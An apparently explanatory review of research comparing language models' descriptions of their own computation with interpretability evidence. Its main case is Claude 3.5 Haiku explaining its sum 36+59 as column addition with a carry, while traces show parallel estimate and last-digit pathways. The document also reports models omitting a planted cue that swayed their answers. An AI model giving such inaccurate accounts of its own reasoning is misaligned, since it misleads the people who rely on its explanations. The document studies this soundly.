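# Language models' descriptions of their own computation compared with mechanistic evidence

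## What is being compared, and how a model's computation is examined

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation that produced the 95 and found parallel pathways, one estimating the sum and another computing its last digit.

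A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, and users often ask the assistant to explain its answers. A self-description is any statement in a model's output about how the model computes, whether it concerns one answer or the model in general. The mechanism is the set of internal steps that cause an output, as far as experiments have established them. A mismatch is a disagreement between the self-description and the mechanism. Finding one requires examining the computation independently of the self-description, which is slow and gives only a partial picture. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of research on Claude, reports that this takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of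 a few dozen words.

### Three kinds of self-description

A retrospective account is a model's explanation of an answer it has already given, in reply to a question such as "how did you get that?" The reply about carrying the 1 is an example. Because the account comes after the answer, it cannot have helped produce the answer. To check the account, researchers have to find out how the model did produce the answer.

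Researchers sometimes know a cause of a model's answer in advance because they introduced it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explanations leave out a cause, but evidence from inside the network is needed to tell whether the model drew on the expert's verdict while writing them, since it could have done so without mentioning it.

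Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. Because these steps come first, they can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether they do by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, without examining the network's internals. A change shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the network used the step in the way the step describes.

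The remaining kind is the general claim, such as that the model adds numbers column by column or picks each word without planning ahead. A general claim covers a very large number of separate computations, so supporting it takes evidence from many prompts, though one well-tested counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a model always does. Evidence from one model may not apply to another.

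### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the activations at "=" can take in something about "36". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as a sum:

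activations after a layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

The activations at any depth are the original input plus everything that earlier parts have added, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The software then selects a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

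So whatever a model has written becomes input to its later forward passes. Claude produced the 95 first, and the sentence about carrying came from later passes, whose input included the 95 and the question about it. A model's earlier answers can strongly influence what it writes next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that, in 19 post-trained models, removing a single pattern from the activations left at most 15% of one answer's influence on the next, whereas removing a random pattern left at least 75%.

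Attention also gives later passes access to activations at earlier positions, so some of what the network computed to reach 95 is still available when it writes the explanation. Eftekharizadeh argues that the explanation is not guaranteed to use it. A model could instead build a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

The same arrangement can help the model when it reasons in writing. Dalton (2026) suggests in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that if an intermediate result, such as a carried 1, is written down, later passes may not have to recover or recompute it.

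### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. They run the model on inputs for which they already know the property of interest, such as whether a sum involves a carry. They record the activations at one layer, fit the classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which does little more than take a weighted sum, because a more powerful classifier might compute the property from other cues, and its success would then reveal little about the network. In careful studies, they also train a probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to fit patterns.

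High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave a small demonstration of this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks simpler than transformers. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with, since accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% when they started with random ones.

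The same caution applies to studies of arithmetic. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes and related readouts to follow multi-digit addition through the layers of a Llama model, and warned that these methods do not prove that the forward pass uses the information they detect. If a model describes carrying and a probe finds a carry inside it, that match is only a reason to look further.

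### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers need suitable units before they can go from identifying what is present in a model's computation to tracing what causes what. Single neurons are poor units because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A better unit is the feature, a pattern of activation that stands for something recognisable, such as "the sum ends in 5".

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) obtains features by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, with a penalty that keeps few of its units active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then replace the original MLPs with the second network and calculate, for one prompt and one output token, how much each active feature contributed to each later one. A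 diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a graph in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

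A graph like this describes the imitation, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. In an 18-layer test model, the best imitation chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs agree exactly, but two networks can produce the same output through different computations. The original method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain part of this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

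### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or text, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. In an ablation, researchers remove or suppress part of the activations. In activation patching, they replace part of the activations with values from another run, usually on a slightly different input. The measured effect is a subtraction:

effect of a part = score on the normal run − score on the run with that part replaced

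The score might be the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas graph in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph predicted that specific answer, which is much stronger evidence for the graph than showing that an intervention changes the output in some way.

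Interventions can separate what a probe detects from what drives behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B and split the pattern it detects into features. Removing the features that also strongly influenced the model's true-or-false answers flipped 13 to 27% of those answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

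A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Dalton found that probes could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, during addition. Dalton then patched activations between pairs of problems chosen so that changing the incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Across 64 pairs, the main patching experiment never produced the predicted answer. A second method, which learns what part of the activation to swap, produced it in 1.6% of cases for an early post-training version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. The model may not use the carry that the probes detect, or it may spread the carry over several places or encode it in a form these methods do not capture. Dalton does not choose between these explanations. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, such results support only the conclusion "not established". According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating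 the direction a probe uses does not delete the information, so researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations before concluding whether the model needed that information.

Positive results can also be misleading. In Eftekharizadeh's most promising case, altering a direction that encoded the expert's choice clearly changed the explanation. But altering a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of it was unrelated to which option the expert had named. In *MIB*, a set of benchmarks for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues (2025) describe patching results that seemed to locate the carry in a Llama model. The patching had probably located the tens digit of the answer, which always varied with the carry in their test problems.

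Even a good causal account is usually incomplete. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything else is disrupted. They report that circuits small enough to understand rarely meet both conditions, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

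### What a claim of mismatch requires

Researchers need a clear reading of a model's self-description before they can claim that it misdescribes the model's computation. Claude's reply is easy to interpret because it names its steps and gives the intermediate results. "I added the two numbers" would have been compatible with almost any mechanism. Models can also give contradictory explanations when the same question is worded differently, so Barez and colleagues recommend rephrasing the question and sampling several replies. This reduces the risk of basing a conclusion on one unrepresentative statement.

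The claim also needs a mechanism that has passed experimental tests. A probe result alone is not enough, and neither is an attribution graph that nobody has checked by intervening in the original model. Claiming that a step the model described never took place requires more care. Current methods miss part of every computation, so failing to find a step is weak evidence that it didn't occur, unless the method would probably have detected it or the steps that were found explain the answer without it. Researchers disagree about whether there is always a single true mechanism to find.

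Finally, the self-description and the mechanism must concern the same computation. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the addition on the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", but Claude explained its method in a separate conversation. They therefore computed another graph for that conversation, working back from the 95 Claude gave there, and found the same addition features. If Claude had written out the column addition before giving the sum, the trace from the bare prompt would not have been a fair test of its explanation, because the carried 1 would have been in the input to the forward pass that produced 95.

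## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 without writing any steps. In the trace of 36 + 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and uses memorised sums of single digits only to get the last digit. The trace doesn't fit either of the other methods Anthropic considered, which were memorising all 10,000 sums and doing the column addition taught at school.

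### From 36 and 59 to 95

The features that matter most are active at the "=" sign, the last token of the prompt "calc: 36+59=". By then attention has brought in information about both numbers. Some of the early features respond to an exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. For 59, one feature responds to any number ending in 9 and another to numbers near 57. The computation then splits into separate paths.

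One pathway estimates the sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. Ameisen and colleagues divide this pathway into a rough path and a somewhat finer one, so they count three pathways in total, while Lindsey and colleagues describe two.

The other pathway produces the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature labelled "_6+_9", where the underscore can be any digit. That feature then activates another for sums ending in 5. The researchers call _6+_9 a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of all the sums would need 10,000.

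The pathways join in the last layers. The estimate raises the probability of numbers around 92, and the last-digit features raise that of numbers ending in 5. Both also feed a feature for sums ending in 95. The number 95 gets the most support, and the model produces both digits as a single token. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the end.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the lookup step has to be there. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a feature took in information about the two numbers *a* and *b* separately:

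input to the feature = f(*a*) + g(*b*)

Suppose the feature is active when this total is above zero, and that it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive, so the sum of all four terms is positive. The same four terms also make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these must be positive. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature that detects only a sum of 5 needs an intermediate stage, which the lookup features provide. In the network that imitates Claude's MLP layers, features for "a number ending in 5" receive input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs with the same result.

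### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

Any ten consecutive integers contain exactly one number with a given last digit, so if the estimate narrows the sum to the nineties and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

The estimate doesn't need to be very good. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest to the estimate is the right answer whenever

|estimate − true sum| < 5

An estimate of 92 is off by 3. The number 95 is 3 away from it, and the next candidate, 85, is 7 away.

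In column addition, the carried 1 makes the first digit of the answer a 9 instead of an 8. In Claude, the estimate determines this digit, so it must use more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties could be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" are precise enough to distinguish 85 from 95. They reflect the fact that 59 is almost 60, so the estimate already includes what the carry would have added.

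### How the researchers tested the pathways

Labels such as "near 36 plus near 60" come from operand plots. Lindsey and colleagues recorded each feature's activation at the "=" sign for all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b range from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a square grid. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers appears as stripes parallel to a side of the square, one that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on both last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. Because the plot covers every prompt of this form, it completely describes the feature's behaviour on them.

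Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to correct some mistakes. When they labelled features only from the ordinary texts that activated them, they mislabelled the _6+_9 feature as "the sum ends in 5", because of what came next in those texts. The difference matters when comparing the mechanism with Claude's explanation, because the correct label describes the input digits, while the mistaken one describes the result.

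Operand plots show only when a feature is active. To find out what the features in the 36 + 59 graph do, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activation in the original model and recorded what changed. The two pathways work largely independently. Reversing the last-digit features for either number suppressed _6+_9, "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 95", but left the estimate mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

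The changes in Claude's answer were less tidy. With the feature for "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. The answer 98 also fits poorly with the label "near 92", because 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92. Together, the features for size must push the answer towards the nineties more strongly than that one label implies. Suppressing _6+_9 itself spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers, as would be expected if the estimate survives and the exact digit is lost.

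Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific test on a different prompt. They noticed that _6+_9 is also active in texts with no plus sign, including tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. In one such list, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which Claude predicted. When the researchers replaced _6+_9 with the feature for _9+_9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Most of the effect passed through the later features for sums, as in the graph. This is good evidence that Claude adds with these features, although the researchers did not try the swap on 36 + 59.

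These interventions are fairly coarse. The researchers altered whole groups of features at once, kept attention fixed and usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. The immediate effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed by how they calculate the graph, so the real tests are the effects further along, above all on the answer.

### Claude's reply, claim by claim

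The user asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and Claude answered 95. Asked to explain briefly how it got that, Claude replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15)", "carried the 1" and "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)". The arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't show that Claude used these steps to get 95.

The claim about the ones is partly right. Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorised fact, as many people do. But the next feature in the pathway represents a sum ending in 5, not specifically 15, so the pathway the researchers describe produces the 5 without a separate 1 to carry.

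The evidence goes against Claude's claim that it carried the 1. In column addition, the tens digit of the answer depends on the ones digits. Suppressing the last-digit features in Claude left its estimate of the sum mostly intact, and that estimate accounts for the 9 in 95 without a carry.

This evidence is still not conclusive, because both methods would produce the altered answers. If Claude used column addition and the 6 became a 9, the ones would add up to 18, the 1 would still carry, and the answer would be 98, as observed. The swap in the journal reference has the same weakness, since 9 + 9 carries just as 6 + 9 does. A better test would replace _6+_9 with a pair that doesn't carry, such as _6+_2. Column addition would then give 88, while an unchanged estimate in the nineties would give 98.

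A carry could also exist in the part of the computation that the graph misses. Dalton, who used probes to read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, calls the results of Lindsey and colleagues suggestive but not definitive evidence about the algorithms inside language models. The evidence therefore indicates that Claude does not need a carry and probably does not use one, but it does not rule one out.

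The evidence doesn't support Claude's claim about the tens either. The pathways contain features for approximate sizes, but no step that adds the digits 3, 5 and 1. One of these features responds to numbers around 30, which could suggest a loose way of adding the tens, but the estimate also reflects the size of the ones. Column addition accounts for that with the carry, and the tens digits alone are not enough to distinguish 85 from 95.

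The word "then" is also wrong, because it puts the tens after the ones, whereas the two pathways run in parallel and combine at the end. Claude's reply leaves out the estimate too. Without it, the last-digit pathway would leave every number ending in 5 as a possible answer.

| Part of the reply | Compared with the trace |
|---|---|
| Added 6 and 9 | Supported: a lookup feature combines the two last digits |
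| Got 15 | Not supported: the pathway yields "ends in 5" |
| Carried the 1 | Contradicted, though no intervention tested a pair that does not carry |
| Added 3, 5 and 1 | Contradicted: an estimate from both whole numbers settles the size |
| Did the ones first, then the tens | Contradicted: the pathways run in parallel |

### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced how Claude produced the answer 95 in the conversation, where it wrote out no working because the user had asked for a one-word answer. However, they used the bare prompt for the interventions on 36 + 59.

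Lindsey and colleagues did not trace the explanation. Their graph for the conversation works backwards from the answer, 95, so it does not show how Claude came to write "carried the 1" two turns later. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. A graph traced back from the word "carried" could help test this. If activations left over from the addition contributed to the explanation, the _6+_9 feature might appear in that graph.

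Without such a trace, it is hard to say what Claude has access to. Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it lacks "metacognitive" insight into them. The evidence for both claims is one reply to one brief question. Claude did not report the estimate in that reply, but it might have done so if the user had asked whether it estimated, or had offered several methods to choose from.

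The account of the addition is incomplete too. The imitation network reconstructs the outputs of Claude's MLP layers with an error of about 22%. This error appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence other features but can't be interpreted. The published diagram is also simplified and leaves out, for example, many features that only mark the text as mathematical.

The lookup features may be partly a product of the method. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen discuss evidence that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Training encourages the imitation network to preserve information but not geometry, so it can split a continuous shape like this into many separate lookup features. Claude's mechanism might therefore have a simpler description than the graph suggests.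 Claude's explanation would still not match it, though, because Ameisen and colleagues read the helix account as another version of the same approach, in which separate calculations at different precisions combine at the end.

The review also points out that an attribution graph records how a model handled one sum, not how it adds in general. The operand plots and the connections between features are somewhat more general, because they cover all sums of two numbers below 100. For Claude's explanation, Lindsey and colleagues published only one reply about one sum. That sum, 36 + 59, involves a carry, so the reply doesn't show how Claude would explain a sum without one.

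### Results from other models

Ameisen and colleagues found some support for the mechanism in another model. Their 18-layer test model, which got 98.6% of the sums right, had similar but less precise features. It had been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant, so a user could not sensibly ask it for an explanation.

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets outside researchers repeat such traces by making attribution graphs of models whose parameters anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The closest repetition of the addition study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method. It studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant model, on all 10,000 sums, and analyzed the model's own neurons instead of using an imitation network.

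For each possible last digit, they looked for neurons that contributed to the answer only when the sum ended in that digit. They scored each neuron by the probability that its contribution is larger for a random sum with that last digit than for a random sum without it. A score of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and a score near 0 or 1 means it separates the two groups almost perfectly. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less.

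A search through thousands of neurons could produce matches like these by chance, so Arora and colleagues repeated it for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. A remainder after division by 3, for example, has no obvious use in adding decimal numbers. They found almost nothing except one neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5, the prime factors of ten. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance matches.

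Arora and colleagues have weaker evidence for the other pathway. They found many neurons associated with particular tens digits, but the patterns were noisier. They suggest that these neurons may be approximating the whole sum instead of computing the tens digit, which would resemble Claude's estimate.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to describe and group the features in graphs for about 200 addition prompts. Almost none of the groups were labelled as arithmetic mechanisms. Most had labels such as "digit tokens" or "year digits", and the two example graphs contained no lookup, size or carry step. The paper attributes this to overly coarse grouping, so the result is not evidence against the two pathways. Arora and colleagues had similar trouble with automatic descriptions. One neuron was closely tied to sums ending in 7, but its description referred to years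 in texts about US presidents. For arithmetic, plotting a feature or neuron against all the sums is much more reliable than labelling it from ordinary text.

None of these studies compares the mechanism with a self-description. Arora and colleagues did not ask Llama how it had added the numbers. No known study repeats the whole comparison on an open model or a later version of Claude. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would be a good candidate, since it can answer the question and researchers have already identified many of the neurons it uses to add.

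## What other studies find inside models that do arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably doesn't carry the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, but "I carried the 1" could still be true of another model. Researchers have studied addition most closely in open models and proposed three main mechanisms: a large collection of narrow rules, calculation with angles, and separate groups of neurons for each digit. None of these accounts describes a carry, although small networks trained only on arithmetic do have one.

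Most of the open models in these studies treat any number up to a few hundred as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one forward pass, as Claude does with 95.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic neither by following a general procedure nor by recalling memorised answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers build up the answer. Llama 3 8B kept 96% of its performance when the researchers left these parts intact and replaced everything else with average activations.

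The model needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, to answer correctly. Most of them follow a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. Each of these neurons becomes active when the numbers in the prompt fit a certain pattern, then raises the scores of answers that go with that pattern. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns or one of the two numbers being in a certain range.

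A single rule like this is too coarse to give the answer, but several together can. If another neuron supports results ending in 8, and a third supports results from 130 to 165, then 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that fits both. All three neurons support it, so it gets the highest score.

To check how common such neurons are, the researchers compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts each heuristic should cover. They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. This figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the categories after looking at how the neurons behaved.

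The categories also affect what this method can reveal about carrying. A neuron that detected a carry would be active whenever the last digits added up to ten or more. On a plot of all pairs of numbers, its activity would form a triangle repeated in every ten-by-ten block. None of the main categories (ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and small sets of results) describes this shape, so a carry neuron could be among the unclassified 9% or in a category that it partly matched.

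### Numbers as angles

Some of these heuristics repeat at regular intervals. For example, a neuron for results ending in 5 is active at 5, 15, 25 and so on. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into waves and shows the period of each, which is the interval at which it repeats. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), such periodic patterns are critical to addition in a GPT-2 model that had received extra training on sums.

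Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training. They recorded GPT-J's activations for every number from 0 to 360 and found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also used a period of 100, and a part that grows steadily with the number. Their description of a number *a* consists of *a* itself and, for each period *T*, two further values:

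cos(360° × *a* / *T*) and sin(360° × *a* / *T*)

These two values place the number on a circle. Adding a value that increases steadily with the number stretches the circle into a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

With a period of 10, each step of 1 turns the hand by 36 degrees. The last digits of 36 and 59 then add up as follows:

6 × 36° = 216°

9 × 36° = 324°

216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°

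180° / 36° = 5

A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so 540 degrees is the same position as 180 degrees, which stands for 5. The numbers 36 and 59 have the same positions as 6 and 9 because every ten adds a full turn. The extra turn in 540 degrees corresponds to the 1 carried in column addition, but it doesn't change the hand's position, so the last digit is correct without a carry to the tens.

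The circle with a period of 100 can supply the tens. Each step on it is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These angles add up to 342 degrees, which represents 95. In principle this circle gives the complete answer, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that a small error would produce the wrong one. Neighbouring digits are ten times further apart on the circle with a period of 10. A rough reading of the first circle and an exact reading of the second would therefore be enough to find the sum, much as Claude combines an estimate with the last digit.

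The network stores cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, so it can't just add the stored values. It needs the equivalent of a rule from trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 6 and 9, this is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer.

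The researchers tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations. A version of the real activations compressed to the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

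This is strong evidence that GPT-J represents numbers this way when it adds. The evidence that it adds by combining angles is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models and took this as compelling evidence for the whole method, but a model could calculate the sum in some other way and then represent the result on a helix. They traced the steps mainly in GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix was also less successful on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it had less effect than the compressed activations, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

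### Separate neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed a mechanism closer to the method taught at school. They looked for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of a three-digit answer. For each column, they scored every MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguished problems with a particular digit pair in that column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, from problems with other pairs there.

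They then swapped one group's activations between two sums. Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, moving its activations from the second sum to the first should change 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs, swaps produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The predicted answer's probability still rose much more than the probabilities of answers with other digits changed.

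These groups are much larger than the sets of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belong to one of these groups. The swaps show that a model can produce the digits fairly independently of one another, but they don't reveal much about how it calculates any one digit.

The main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues kept 347 + 231 = 578 as the original sum and took the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if those activations included the carry, and 572 if they included only the last digit. Answers without the carry gained far more probability than answers with it.

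If each column were added entirely on its own, 347 + 415 would come out as 752 instead of 762, so something else must supply the missing information. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism deals with carries, but they did not find it. It could compute an ordinary carry, or it could estimate the whole sum, which would make a carry unnecessary.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) offers some evidence that an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, forms an estimate when adding. The researchers converted the model's intermediate activations into predictions of the answer at each layer. On larger sums, the numbers predicted after the attention step came much closer to the right answer at layer 28, but the exact answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40. The researchers did not alter the approximate value to see whether the exact answer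 depended on it.

### Small networks that carry

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three-digit sums, with each digit as a separate token. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of ten or more from smaller ones. Attention in the second layer brings in information from the column to the right and determines whether a 1 needs to be carried. The last MLP then adds the 1.

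Kruthoff tested the last step by removing that MLP. On sums where only the tens column carries, the networks then got the hundreds digit right in 14% of cases and exactly 1 too low in the other 86%. On sums without carries, each digit was still right at least 90% of the time. In one network, Kruthoff found about 86 neurons whose removal left every sum without a carry correct and made every sum with a carry wrong by the missing 1. Claude's explanation lacks this kind of evidence, in which removing the proposed carrying step makes the answer wrong by exactly the amount carried.

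Longer numbers add a difficulty, because a 1 may have to be carried through several columns. In 555 + 448, the units add up to 13 and the other two columns to 9 each. Carrying the 1 from the units turns both 9s into 10s, so the answer is 1003. A person can work from right to left, one column at a time, but a model that writes from left to right has to account for the 1 from the units before it writes the first digit.

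Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe how small networks solve this. The network gives each column one of three values:

- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, because the column cannot carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, because it must carry
- uncertain if they add up to 9, because it carries only if it receives a 1

An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the tens and hundreds are both uncertain and the units have the value 1, so all three columns carry and the answer starts with 1.

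Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks on numbers of up to 15 digits, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. Two of these could only subtract. In the other 27, an automated search found the parts needed for this method, in positions and an order that would let the method work. The researchers confirmed each candidate part's role by ablation.

Ablation can show that a network needs a part to answer correctly, but not that the part transmits a carry, so they ran more specific tests on four of the networks. When they swapped activations between a problem whose deciding column carried and one whose deciding column didn't, only the answer digit that should have received the 1 changed. Swaps between problems that both carried or both didn't left that digit unchanged, so the effect came from the carry and not from swapping itself. When they varied the signal gradually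 between "no carry" and "carry", the answer switched abruptly from one digit to the next, as it should if the network adds either 0 or 1.

The researchers had identified 48 of the 152 parts of a five-digit network. When they replaced the activations of all the other parts with averages, the network kept 94% of its accuracy on addition. It kept none when they preserved a random set of 48 parts instead. With a harsher replacement, using activations from other problems, the identified parts preserved only 62%. The researchers say they did not find which part selects the column that decides the carry.

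Early versions of these networks failed on long chains of carries, so Quirke and colleagues increased the share of difficult problems to 60% of the final training data. Training on ordinary text puts no comparable pressure on a language model to learn an exact procedure for carrying through a long row of 9s.

A network that carries may still not have learned a rule for adding numbers of any length. Kruthoff's networks, trained on three-digit sums, got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data raised that to nearly 100%. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports the same pattern in other models, which add almost perfectly up to the length used in training but whose accuracy collapses beyond it. "I carried the 1" can therefore be true of one sum even though the network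 does not follow the general procedure that the phrase suggests.

### Why carries are hard to find in large models

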